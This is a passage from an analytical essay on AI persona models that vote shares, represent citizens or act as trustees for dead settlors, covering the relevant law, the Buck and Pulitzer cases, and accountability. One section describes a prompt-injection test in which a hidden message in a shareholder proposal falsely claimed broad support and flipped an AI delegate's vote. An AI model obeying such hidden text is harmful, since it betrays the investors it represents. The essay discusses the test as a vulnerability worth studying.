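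Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a model trained on her own preferences. (Fulay also worked on the MIT voting experiment.) They set out five criteria for any system of this kind:

- **Individual representation:** whether it captures one investor's particular values instead of making her choose a bundle.
- **Fidelity:** how accurately it turns those values into votes.
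- **Preference quality:** whether the votes reflect what she would think after learning about the proposal.
- **Cost:** whether it can work for millions of investors.
- **Engagement:** whether it helps investors understand and take part in decisions.

A policy menu captures investors' individual views poorly. An investor who supports climate proposals, except in the industry where she works, won't find that policy on the list. Another proposal is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who draft guidelines for the manager. This should produce better-informed views but leaves out nearly everyone else. Fulay and colleagues expect AI representatives to combine personal detail with low cost.

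Each representative would start from questions about the investor's background and opinions, with room for her to explain her reasons. It would then estimate the probability that she supports a given proposal. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of the money and adds them up:

support = Σ vᵢ × pᵢ, where vᵢ = sᵢ ÷ Σ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the amount investor i has put in, vᵢ is her share of the fund, and pᵢ is her predicted probability of voting yes. The fund can use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a yes or a no. This choice can reverse the result, and Fulay and colleagues leave it open.

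Suppose a fund has three investors, Farah, Goran and Hana, with stakes of 60, 30 and 10.

| Investor | Share of the fund | Predicted support | Yes votes if the fund adds probabilities | Yes votes if it rounds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 60% | 0.4 | 24% | 0% |
| Goran | 30% | 0.9 | 27% | 30% |
| Hana | 10% | 0.9 | 9% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% | 40% |

If the fund casts all its shares with the majority, it votes yes if it adds the probabilities and no if it rounds them. Rounding is more likely to give the true majority here, because Farah's stake is larger than the other two combined and she will probably vote no. But in a fund with a million equal investors, each with a predicted support of 0.4, rounding would put support at zero, although about 400,000 of them would vote yes. Adding the probabilities would give the correct figure of 40%.

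Large funds are more like the second case, so adding probabilities will usually estimate total support better. But no investor really casts a vote. The formula divides Farah's stake 40 to 60 even if she holds a firm opinion, because the division measures the model's uncertainty about her.

Farah can fix this herself. Under the proposal, investors would receive notice of their representative's decisions and reasons, and could correct the representative. If Farah replies in time that she supports the proposal, the total rises to 96% with probabilities and 100% with rounding.

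People who wouldn't pick a policy from a menu may not answer these messages either. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity will depend on how much time investors spend teaching their representatives. An investor who spends none gets a model of people like her. And if the fund only wants to know total support, it could survey a few thousand investors. The case for individual representatives therefore rests on giving each investor her own say, but persona models have so far been worst at predicting individuals.

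Fulay and colleagues concede several other risks. It is unclear who bears the manager's legal duties when a model votes, and investors may find it hard to contest a decision they can't trace. The models may be more accurate for some groups than for others. Many representatives could also react the same way at once, as trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated selling worsened a sudden fall in share prices. Investors might also stop paying attention, although Fulay and colleagues reply that most investors have so little influence now that even an imperfect representative could increase it. This is fair, but only a pilot could show whether the representatives' explanations would interest investors.

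They also hope representatives will one day vote as investors would with more time and knowledge. This would no longer be delegate-style representation, and the drift towards the models' own positions in the MIT experiment is a reason to be wary of it.

### A delegate that changed its mind

A small experiment suggests that AI representatives can be corrupted, although Fulay and colleagues call them "incorruptible". In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on corporate governance, such as his distrust of concentrated power. He then asked it about a real shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no and gave the same reasons he would have given.

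Next he hid a message in the proposal, invisible to human readers, claiming that large investors and both main advisory firms supported the measure. The delegate switched its vote to yes. He notes that models often detect such messages, but this one sometimes didn't. Although one match is weak evidence of fidelity, one success is enough to show that an attack can work. If a million investors used representatives built on the same model, one hidden message might change many of their votes at once, whereas a misleading leaflet has to persuade each reader separately.

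### How asset managers used AI in 2026

The AI systems that fund managers adopted in 2026 don't try to represent individual investors. In January, JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm told staff it would stop using outside proxy advisers in the United States, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). Proxy advisers recommend how to vote, and two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. JPMorgan replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

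Accounts differ on how much Proxy IQ decides. The law firm Paul, Weiss says in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* that JPMorgan relies on AI tools to make voting decisions. But Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) say in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers, and Private Banker International mentions an internal stewardship team as well as the technology in *JPMorgan ends proxy advisers*. Humans therefore seem to keep the final decision.

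The system has to follow somebody's principles, presumably the manager's. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, likewise evaluate an AI adviser that applies ISS's guidelines to shareholder proposals, so it imitates a policy rather than a person. That kind of imitation seems fairly easy. When the political scientist gave a model ISS's principles and 35 real proposals, he could get it to agree with ISS on more than 90% of them, but small changes in the wording of his instructions noticeably changed the agreement rate. Jane Sadowsky, a company director, argues more generally in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) that AI doesn't eliminate judgment but moves it to the people who design the model and decide when to override it.

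A manager who votes clients' shares lacks the freedom Clara has with her own. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces the current practice to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor treated voting a pension plan's shares as a fiduciary act, to be done only for the plan's members. Brian Daly, who heads the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) division that oversees investment managers, called AI a "compelling opportunity" for them but said they would have to train it, oversee its output and be able to audit it, according to ESG Dive. He also said a system able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

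A manager may also be able to choose not to vote. Daly said in a January speech that "not voting makes sense in many situations", a remark that Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) quotes in connection with index funds. A fund that can't find out what its investors want could reasonably abstain instead of predicting their wishes.

### Why a citizen's vote is personal

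Like a shareholder, a citizen may vote selfishly or on a whim. But her vote doesn't come from property. She can't sell it, she can't buy a second one, and in most elections she has to cast it herself. Some countries make exceptions. Britain, for example, lets a voter who can't reach the polling station appoint a proxy, who must also be entitled to vote.

Part of the reason is that an election binds everybody, including those who lose. A shareholder who dislikes the result can usually sell her shares, while a citizen can't easily leave the country. Losers have more reason to accept a result if each of their fellow citizens had an equal chance to choose. If a model forecasts Tomas's vote instead, his neighbours don't have that reason.

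Another reason is the secret ballot, which protects voters from bribery and threats because nobody can check how they voted. A persona model would need a detailed record of a person's political opinions, and whoever ran the model could read its prediction. An employer or a government could then pressure people before they voted.

Asking a model for advice is different from letting it vote. In November 2024 Californians faced ten statewide propositions and an official guide of 128 pages, as well as local contests for judges and school boards. A model that knew a voter's values could help her with the parts of the ballot she would otherwise leave blank or guess at, and she would still mark the ballot herself. However, the political scientist expects campaigns to start drafting propositions to suit the models that summarise them.

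### The Brazilian experiment

An early test of models that predict citizens' choices used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes how 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The pairs came from 67 proposals in the candidates' programmes, such as expanding clean energy or subsidised pharmacies. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, then had the models predict the choices of the other half.

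LLaMA-2 7B was the most accurate model, at 76.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B scored about 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The models also usually did better than a rule that assumes people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. A voter's choice of candidate therefore leaves out some of what she thinks about policy.

These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The models also received only traits of the people in the test, such as age, education and political leaning, and none of their choices. They predicted what someone of that description would prefer, so they weren't persona models in the full sense.

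All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one. In an election, such a gap could change the result. Suppose 1,000 liberals all support a measure and 1,000 conservatives all oppose it. If models vote for them and are right about 80% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives, the liberals' models cast 800 votes in favour and the conservatives' models cast 300. The measure passes by 1,100 to 900, although the people are evenly split.

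The experiment had more success with the group as a whole. The choices of a random 5% of the 267 participants explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among the whole group. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. Such predictions are useful for finding out what a population wants when few people answer, but using them this way doesn't require giving anyone's model a vote.

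By 2026 Gudiño-Rosero had concluded that autonomous AI should not make political decisions. He worried that people who trusted their models would stop trying to understand what they were voting for, and that governments could use the models' political data to watch or manipulate citizens. He proposed that citizens should control the models, code and data that represent them. If that proved too hard to govern safely, he would instead model elected representatives from their public records and use those models only to support decisions.

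### What people tell their representatives

The Brazilian volunteers had no reason to withhold information, because nothing depended on the predictions. People whose representatives make real decisions might choose carefully how much to tell them. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) study this in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

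In their model, two people each have a preference that a single number can express. Each person's representative starts from a default, which is its estimate of what people in general want, and moves towards her preference as she tells it more:

learned preference = λ × her preference + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ ranges from 0 (she tells it nothing) to 1 (she tells it everything). The group's decision is the average of the two learned preferences. Each person wants a decision close to her own preference, but explaining herself takes time and reduces her privacy, and this burden rises steeply as she approaches full disclosure.

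Suppose two business partners, Alice and Bob, are deciding what percentage of profits to give to charity, and the default is 5%. If Alice wants 9% and Bob wants 1%, each has to speak up to stop the other from pulling the decision away. Under one plausible assumption about how much effort speaking up takes, both choose a λ of about 0.63. Their representatives' errors cancel out, and the decision is 5%, halfway between what they want.

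If both partners want 9%, each relies partly on the other to do the explaining. At the same cost, λ falls to about 0.39 and the decision is only roughly 6.6%. They would have done better to talk to each other. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, people on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side, and nobody reveals everything.

A person can even benefit from saying little to their representative. If Alice wants 9% and Bob wants 6%, and explaining takes this much effort, Bob does best by telling his representative nothing. Alice explains enough to move hers to 7%, Bob's stays at 5%, and the decision is 6%, which is what Bob wanted. If both had stated their preferences directly, the decision would have been 7.5%.

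Representatives never bring the group's decision closer to its members' preferences overall than direct participation does. They can still be worthwhile when taking part directly is very time-consuming, because the time they save may matter more than the worse decision. This applies much more to a small investor with hundreds of votes a year than to a citizen who votes every few years.

The results come from mathematics and simulations of two people, not observations of real groups. In a fund with a million investors, people would presumably be more tempted to leave the explaining to others. The model also assumes that people can withhold information but can't lie, although some ways of counting votes reward exaggeration. If a fund adds probabilities, Farah, who leans slightly against a proposal, can tell her representative that she firmly opposes it. This lowers her predicted support from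 0.4 to 0 and the fund's total from 60% to 36%. If the fund rounds each probability to a yes or no before adding, she gains nothing by exaggerating, because it already counts her as a no.

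## Authority after death and models of deceased owners

An owner can correct the model that represents her, or stop using it, only while she is alive. Her instructions, however, may have legal force for decades after her death. Some lawyers propose adding a persona model to those instructions so that her family or company could keep getting new decisions from the model.

### What ends at death and what survives

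An agent's authority ends when the principal dies or, under the modern American rule, when the agent learns of the death. This applies even to a durable power of attorney, a document that lets one person keep acting for another through dementia or a coma. An office falls vacant when its holder dies, so Ines Moreau could not leave her job to her daughter in her will. After her death, her double would no longer be her tool either, because whoever kept it running would be its user.

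*A Right to Be Left Dead* explains that what happens to a legal interest when its holder dies depends on how the law classifies it. In general, rights that protect a person's dignity end at death, while property passes to somebody else, often with conditions attached. Property is therefore the main way for a dead owner's wishes to keep their force.

A will determines who receives a person's property after death, and a trust can control that property for much longer. The settlor, who creates the trust, transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. Many settlors also write a letter of wishes, in which they might ask the trustee to pay for schooling but not for cars. The trustee should consider the letter but doesn't have to follow it.

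Some arrangements for voting shares also survive the owner's death. An irrevocable proxy that secures a loan normally continues after the borrower dies, because it protects the lender. In a voting trust, shareholders transfer their shares to a trustee who votes them under an agreement, so one shareholder's death doesn't interrupt the voting. In both cases, the power belongs to a person or organisation that received it while the owner was alive.

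A person who creates a trust may keep the right to amend or cancel it during her life. Rounds explains in *Amending Or Terminating The Revocable Inter Vivos Trust By Proxy* that someone with her power of attorney may use that right for her only if the power of attorney or the trust provides for it. The right ends at her death, so a model can't amend the trust afterward to cut off her son, even if it correctly predicts that she would have done so. If she had made the trust irrevocable from the start, even she couldn't have changed it merely by changing her mind.

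The philosopher Barry Lam (2019) thinks the law already gives the dead too much control over their wealth. Dead people can't vote, even if others know their views well, and Lam finds no principled reason to treat their wealth differently. If Lam is right, neither an ordinary trust nor a persona model that manages a dead founder's shares has a good justification. Most legal systems do enforce the wishes of the dead, but within limits.

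### Limits on dead-hand control

In law, dead-hand control is the power of a dead person's instructions over property and people. The rule against perpetuities traditionally limits how long this control can last. A future interest in property is valid under the rule only if it must vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest is created. An interest vests when it belongs to somebody without further conditions. A trust tied to the life of a two-year-old grandchild who lives to 92 can last for the grandchild's remaining 90 years plus 21 more, or 111 in total.

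Many American states have repealed or weakened the rule. South Dakota lets a private trust last forever, and Nevada allows 365 years. Waggoner (2010), in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, reports that the American Law Institute called this move towards perpetual trusts ill advised. *Which the Deader Hand?* defends the reforms, arguing that the rule is too crude and that property law now deals with most of the old problems in other ways.

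A long trust often disappoints the settlor, the person who created it. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, David Horton describes what the law professors Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord call the dead hand paradox: the more a settlor tries to control the details, the less likely she is to get what she wanted. For example, she may forbid the sale of shares in a company that later fails. Courts traditionally change a private trust only if every beneficiary agrees and the change would not defeat one of the settlor's material purposes. Some states now also let certain trustees move a trust's assets into a new trust with different terms without asking a judge, which is called "decanting."

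Another Jotwell review describes the Thellusson trust in Britain, which was supposed to accumulate a fortune but after 63 years was worth only slightly more than at the start. Directions of this kind lead to lawsuits, which use up the money.

A persona model seems to offer a way around the paradox because it could respond to the failing company as the settlor would have, instead of applying an instruction she wrote before anyone foresaw the failure. Two American cases show how courts have handled unforeseen events without such a model.

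### Mrs. Buck's money

Beryl Buck lived in Marin County, near San Francisco, from 1935 until she died in 1975. She left most of her estate to a charitable trust for the county's needy and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The gift included 69,156 shares in a small oil company. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) reports that the tax authorities valued the shares at about $11.7 million and that Shell bought them in 1979 for $253 million. Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

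The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, came to believe that some of it should go to neighbouring counties. Its rules let it change a gift's purpose if its distribution committee was unanimous, but in January 1984 the committee voted four to two for a change, with one abstention. The foundation then asked a court to apply cy pres (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"). This doctrine lets a court redirect a gift to a similar purpose if the original charitable purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable and the donor also had a more general charitable intention.

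The foundation argued that Mrs. Buck would not have limited her gift to affluent Marin if she had known its value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*. John Simon, a Yale professor, called this "posthumous surprise". She had thought her gift was a suitable size for one county, but it grew into one of the country's twenty largest foundations. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, who had lived next door to her for decades, insisted that she would have chosen Marin whatever the amount. He also remembered that she and her husband had thought the shares were worth far more than their market price.

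After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned. Judge Homer Thompson found that Mrs. Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, and its money passed to a new foundation in Marin, as the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* recounts.

A persona model of Mrs. Buck might have saved some of those fees if both sides had agreed in advance to accept its answer. If they hadn't agreed on one model, each side could have commissioned its own. Any such model would have had little evidence about the question that divided them. Her five wills, signed between 1961 and 1973, all restricted the money to Marin, so a model would probably have recommended Marin too, but none of the wills addressed what to do with $253 million. Her last will did provide for other charities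 if its purposes became impossible to carry out, but one of her lawyers had added that clause to secure a tax deduction. A model trained on her papers could easily attribute his intentions to her.

Even if a perfect model had shown that the donor would have favoured sharing the money, that would probably not have won the case. The court had to decide whether spending it in Marin had become impracticable, and the foundation's own director had written in 1983 that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the income available. A donor's likely change of heart doesn't make her original purpose impracticable. Dale suggests that donors who want to prevent such disputes could add a sentence insisting that they mean what they wrote.

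### Pulitzer's newspaper

Joseph Pulitzer, the publisher of the New York *World*, died in 1911 and left his newspaper shares in trust, with his three sons as trustees. He let them sell the company that published his St. Louis paper, but withheld any power to sell the stock of the *World*'s publishing company "under any circumstances whatever". He told his descendants to preserve the *World* "from motives higher than mere gain".

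The *World* and its two sister papers lost almost $2 million in 1930. By early 1931 they had enough reserves to last about three months, and Pulitzer's sons asked a New York court for permission to sell the papers. Judge Foley granted it in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*. He reasoned that a man of Pulitzer's business ability could not have wanted publication to continue "from mere vanity" until nothing was left. He concluded that Pulitzer's main purpose must have been to provide an income for his children and preserve the capital for his grandchildren.

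This guess may have been wrong. Pulitzer had written that he sacrificed his health for the *World*, and he worded the ban on selling it very strongly. A persona model trained on his writings might have told his sons to keep publishing.

Foley probably would have allowed the sale anyway. He preferred to rely on a court's power to protect beneficiaries from losing the trust's property, even when the person who created the trust has forbidden a sale. Fourteen of the fifteen people then in line to inherit the capital were children. Foley also quoted an Illinois ruling that in an emergency a court must "occupy the place of the party creating the trust" and do what he would have ordered if he had foreseen it. That resembles a persona model's task, but nothing in a model built only to imitate Pulitzer faithfully would make it put the children's needs above his pride.

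Foley refused to approve the buyer or the price, because those were matters for the company's directors. The papers sold for about $5 million, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *New York Paper* (1931). Foley wrote in a later ruling on the same trust, *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1934), that Pulitzer had planned for his family to control the *World* for as long as New York's perpetuities law allowed. Economic necessity ended the plan after 20 years.

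### From the virtual clone to the settlor-trained trustee

In 2012 three estate lawyers suggested that software could one day replace such guesses. *The Virtual Clone Trustee*, published in Trusts & Estates, describes the perfect trustee as an imaginary identical twin of the client who shares all his values, makes every decision as he would, and can live forever.

Clara Lindqvist's twin, Anna, couldn't take Clara's seat on a board because the shareholders had not elected Anna. In a trust, the law lets the settlor, the person whose property goes into it, choose who manages that property. A virtual clone named by the settlor in the trust deed would therefore not have Anna's problem. This makes trusts more promising than boards for persona models, though the law would still have to accept the clone as a trustee.

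The technology of 2012 was much less promising. Blum's *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* describes the plan to combine observations of a client's daily behaviour with the results of tests such as the Rorschach inkblots and the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, so that a program could predict the client's decisions. Personality tests are a poor substitute for a record of what somebody decided. Instead of a virtual clone, Blum offered ten tips for helping human trustees.

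Language models revived the idea, and in May 2025 two lawyers at McGuireWoods, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, proposed a "settlor-trained" AI trustee in the same magazine. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, explains that a settlor could train a model on emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. He calls the model a "living letter of wishes" and uses the Buck and Pulitzer cases to show why trustees might want to ask a dead settlor new questions.

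Panasonic built a model of its founder, Konosuke Matsushita, who died in 1989, from his writings, speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. The company said it did so because fewer and fewer people had received training from him directly (The Japan Times, 2024). The model's answers can be very general. When asked whether living well means living long, it recommended remembering "the spirit of youth" (Fortune, *Japan's 'god of management' has come back as an AI avatar*, 2024). Panasonic also hopes the model will help with business decisions (Duan, *Japan's 'God of Management' Comes Back to Life as AI Model*, 2024). None of these reports describes it as having a vote or a veto.

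Murphy and Hirsch would let a settlor go further. In the most cautious version of their proposal, a human trustee asks the model for advice and then decides. The model could also share power with human co-trustees, or act as a trust director, someone other than the trustee whom the trust deed allows to give the trustee binding instructions. In the most radical version, the model makes the main decisions with minimal human oversight.

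Software can't hold these posts. Murphy notes that most states accept only individuals and certain organisations, such as banks and trust companies, as trustees. Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that AI also can't meet a trustee's duties and should do only operational work, because a trustee's own judgement is central to the role.

Murphy's workaround is to make an LLC the trustee. A human manages the LLC, and its operating agreement (the contract that sets its internal rules) requires the manager to follow the model. This may not work in every state. A survey of state laws cited in O'Brien's *Law Firms as Trust Directors* found that New Hampshire, South Dakota and Tennessee expressly let an LLC advise or direct a trust. In other states, an LLC may first need a charter as a bank or trust company, and a state that lets an LLC direct a trust may still not let it be the trustee.

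### A family sells its company, or doesn't

Suppose Edith Brandt founded a company that makes bakery ovens. When she died, 80% of its shares were in a trust for her children, Nora and Leo, and her grandchildren. Nora and Leo each own another 10% outright. The trustee is an LLC managed by Samuel Ortiz, the family's former accountant. The LLC's operating agreement requires him to put every major decision to a persona model of Edith and follow its answer.

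Ten years after Edith's death, a competitor offers $90 million for all the shares. The trust would receive $72 million. Leo wants to sell, but Nora, who runs the company, doesn't. Edith turned down four offers, all when profits were rising. Profits are now falling, and the company's largest customer may leave. The model recommends refusing the offer.

Legally, the LLC decides what happens to the trust's shares. In practice, the model's answers determine the outcome, and Ortiz has considerable influence over them because he chooses which accounts the model sees and how to phrase the question. The model may give one answer when asked whether Edith would sell her company and another when asked whether she would risk her grandchildren's inheritance.

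If the competitor wanted to merge with the company instead of buying its shares, the company's directors would first have to approve the merger themselves, and the model could determine only how the trust voted afterwards.

The operating agreement needs to let the human manager, Ortiz, refuse some of the model's answers, but not every answer he disagrees with. Murphy says the manager would protect the trust against the model's errors and hallucinations, which he can't do if he must always follow the model. If he could overrule it whenever he disagreed, he would be making the decisions himself. The agreement could let him refuse an answer that relies on a factual error, such as that Edith's husband is still alive. It would also have to let him refuse an answer that would make the LLC breach its duties to the beneficiaries. A trustee normally has a duty to invest prudently, so this second exception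 could cover most of the decisions that people would dispute.

Nora and Leo can't veto the LLC's decision just because they are beneficiaries. They can ask a court to intervene, and Leo would cite the ruling on Pulitzer's newspaper. His case is harder because Pulitzer's trustees wanted to sell and Edith's trustee does not. He would have to show that keeping the shares endangers the trust. A judge could at most treat the model's answer as some evidence of what Edith wanted.

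**Who is liable?** Suppose the LLC refuses the offer, the customer leaves, and the company is worth only $50 million a year later. The trust's shares have fallen from $72 million to $40 million, and Leo sues the LLC for the $32 million loss. The operating agreement is no defence, because it is a contract between the LLC, its owners and Ortiz, not the beneficiaries. The trust deed is a better defence if Edith wrote that the trustee could keep the shares even at a loss. Many states won't enforce a clause that excuses bad faith or reckless indifference, but an honest mistake about one customer is probably neither.

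If Leo wins, he may find that the LLC owns almost nothing of its own. He could then try to show that Ortiz knowingly took part in a breach of trust. Ortiz would be in an awkward position, since he could have lost his job for disobeying the model. A careful accountant would want insurance before taking such a job.

If the model had recommended selling, and the LLC had sold against Nora's wishes, the sale would probably stand. The law generally protects a buyer who deals with a trustee in good faith. Nora could still sue the LLC if the price was too low.

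Other versions of Murphy and Hirsch's proposal would divide these powers differently.

| Role of Edith's model | Who decides on the sale | Who can refuse | Who answers to the beneficiaries for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Human trustee | Human trustee | Human trustee |
| Shared power, where a sale needs the agreement of the model and a human trustee | Both together | Either one | Human trustee, for their own part |
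| Trust director, acting through an LLC | The LLC | Trustee, but usually only in extreme cases | The LLC, unless state law or the trust deed excuses it |
| Main decision-maker, with an LLC as trustee | The LLC, following the model | Manager, where the operating agreement allows it | The LLC, and perhaps its manager |

### How a directed trust can leave nobody responsible

*From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* recounts that American law once barred trustees from delegating anything they could reasonably do themselves. Trustees may now hire investment managers, but O’Brien notes that they must choose those managers carefully and keep monitoring them. In a directed trust, by contrast, the trust director's power comes from the settlor, so a trustee who follows the director's instructions is largely safe from liability.

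Someone else should then be responsible for the decision. The Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017 generally gives a director the same duties as a trustee, and O'Brien reports that 20 jurisdictions have enacted it. Some other states let a trust deed remove those duties.

Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, describes a trust that he says is lawful in several states. It holds a family business and can last forever. Its terms drop the duty of good faith and excuse the trustee from liability for nearly everything. A director who isn't a fiduciary controls the investments and leaves the decisions to an AI platform, which moves assets without a human reviewing each change. If the platform loses the family's money, the director owed them no duty, the trustee was only following instructions, and the software isn't a person. The beneficiaries can't complain because they aren't told that the trust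 exists.

Those waivers would protect a careless human director just as well, so AI is not the root of the problem. But Erskine has reason to think AI makes it worse, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily and have even less reason to check one when a waiver protects them from the consequences of its mistakes. His example involves ordinary investment software. A director using a persona model could also tell an angry beneficiary that Edith would have made the same decision.

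Edith could prevent most of this by naming one human fiduciary who must answer for every decision, and by requiring yearly reports to Nora and Leo. Her lawyers might object that this would remove some of the protection that attracts trustees to directed trusts.

### Estate tax and creditors

Many wealthy people put property in trusts during their lives so that its later growth in value escapes estate tax. American law still applies the tax if the settlor, the person who created the trust, kept certain powers over the property, such as the power to decide who enjoys it. Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through a model could bring the trust back into her taxable estate.

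Suppose Edith's shares were worth $10 million when she put them in the trust and $60 million when she died. The $50 million of growth is subject to estate tax if she kept control of the shares, but not if she gave it up. At the top federal rate of 40%, the tax on that growth would be $20 million, assuming she had used up her tax-free allowance.

Shares in a family company carry an extra tax risk. If the settlor keeps the right to vote the shares she puts in trust, even indirectly, and her family holds enough of the company, the tax rules treat her as still enjoying them. If Edith retrains a model every month and it votes the trust's shares while she is alive, that looks very much like an indirect vote.

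Edith would be safer if she never changed the model after creating the trust. It would then resemble a long set of written instructions, which settlors may always leave. But if she lived another 25 years, the model would reflect the opinions she held 25 years before her death. Later training that makes the model more faithful could therefore make the trust more expensive. If she instead created the trust in her will, she wouldn't face this choice, because the shares would count as part of her estate anyway.

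Asset protection raises a similar problem. Creditors generally can't take property that a debtor has given away honestly and completely. If a bank sued Edith while she was alive, it would ask for the model's training records. If the records showed that she had retrained the model the week before it recommended paying her brother $500,000, the bank could argue that she still controlled the money. A judge might then let the bank collect its debt from the trust.

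### Control without an end

Pulitzer's ban on selling the *World* failed because circumstances changed, and living people had to make a new decision. A model of a dead owner could keep issuing new instructions as circumstances changed. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, fears that this would let the dead rule the living indefinitely, keeping property off the market and concentrating wealth. He argues that the states that weakened the rule against perpetuities didn't anticipate such technology, and he urges lawmakers to reconsider.

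Restoring the rule would help only partly. It limits how long a settlor can delay outright ownership of the property, but her model could still manage it until then, which could be 111 years. Charitable trusts can last forever with or without the rule. Lawmakers could instead end a model's power after a fixed period, or let adult beneficiaries dismiss it by majority vote.

Edith could make her model very difficult to dismiss. If she left the LLC to Nora and Leo, they could agree to rewrite its operating agreement and retire the model. She might instead leave the LLC to a second trust whose only purpose was to keep the model running. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks American law most likely already permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. She argues that the law traditionally required human beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim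 could monitor the trustee. Without human beneficiaries, Edith's second trust might have nobody with a reason to switch the model off.

Founders can also arrange for their control to end. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, under which the founders' control lapses when too few of them remain. Edith's trust has no such limit, and her model could outlast everyone who knew her.

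### Could a model interpret vague wishes better than a court?

Suppose Edith's trust deed lets the trustee pay for her grandchildren's "education", and a grandson asks for $30,000 to attend flying school. A judge would have to interpret that one word, with evidence from several relatives who have an interest in the result. A model of Edith could search forty years of her letters and find that she paid for a nephew's carpentry training but refused to pay for a niece's cookery course in Tuscany. Before relying on the model, the trustee could test it on requests that Edith had decided herself.

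In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro argues that judges who ask ChatGPT what laws mean are making a category error, because a language model predicts sequences of words without access to their meaning, and a more reliable model would have the same defect. If he is right, Edith's model can't interpret her trust deed. But it could still predict her answer or find the letter about carpentry, and a trustee could then read the letter and interpret the deed. His objection matters much more if the model's answer is final, because people might not bother to read the letter.

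A court's task also differs from a persona model's. The court determines what Edith meant by "education" when she signed the deed, while the model predicts what she would say about flying school. That prediction may reflect what most grandmothers would say. Even a correct prediction might be legally wrong, because a living settlor can't change an irrevocable trust just by saying something new.

Horton's review ends with an old remark that an ordinary mind's judgement today is "incomparably preferable" to a genius's guess from two decades ago. A persona model can use today's accounts, so its defenders could reply that its guess is not two decades old. But it still has to infer how Edith would have reacted to events she never saw, and tests have found persona models weakest at this kind of prediction.

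### Whether the heirs can disagree

In *The Fifth Inheritance*, Patricia Annino (2026) is concerned less with who holds formal power than with "whether anyone feels free to disagree" once a model of a deceased relative has answered. She imagines a family council, twenty years from now, asking a model what grandmother would have done about a difficult problem, and the room falling silent when it answers. Annino has advised wealthy families for more than forty years, and many of them struggle with a "founder shadow", in which the founder's influence keeps the next generation from developing its own judgement.

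This objection applies even when the model only gives advice. If Nora and Leo always do what their mother's model recommends, their right to refuse makes very little difference. In Sim and colleagues' study in Singapore, people sometimes reversed their choices about resuscitation after reading an AI proxy's recommendation. A recommendation in a dead mother's voice may be even harder to reject.

Heirs already argue about what their parents would have wanted, though, and the one who claims to have known them best often has an advantage. A model that can cite Edith's letters might reduce that advantage. The family could also ask the model how Edith dealt with similar problems, rather than what they should do, and write down their own views before reading its answer. And if Edith wanted her children to run the company in their own way, a faithful model of her would refuse to tell them whether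 to sell.

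## Who answers for the decision and who controls the model

Edith Brandt will never have to defend what her model recommends. Accountability has four parts: when a decision harms somebody, a living decision-maker may have to explain it, pay for the harm, accept punishment or lose the job, and act differently in future. A persona model can produce an explanation, but that may have little to do with how it reached its answer. It has no money or job to lose, and it may repeat the same mistake until somebody changes it. People therefore have to do all four on the model's behalf, and different people may have to do different parts.

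### One refused valve

Suppose Ines Moreau's firm lets her persona model decide requests for spare parts for a plant in California, but a buyer, Ben Okafor, must confirm each decision. In March a supervisor asks for $4,000 to replace a worn safety valve on an air compressor. The model recommends waiting until the next quarter. Okafor confirms this within seconds, as he does about forty times a day. Two weeks later the compressor's tank bursts and injures Rosa Delgado, a truck driver making a delivery for another company.

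| | Explain the refusal | Pay Delgado | Face punishment or removal | Prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau, the person represented | Can explain her habits but not this refusal | The firm normally pays for her carelessness at work | Yes, if she carelessly let the model decide | Can correct the model's records, if the firm lets her |
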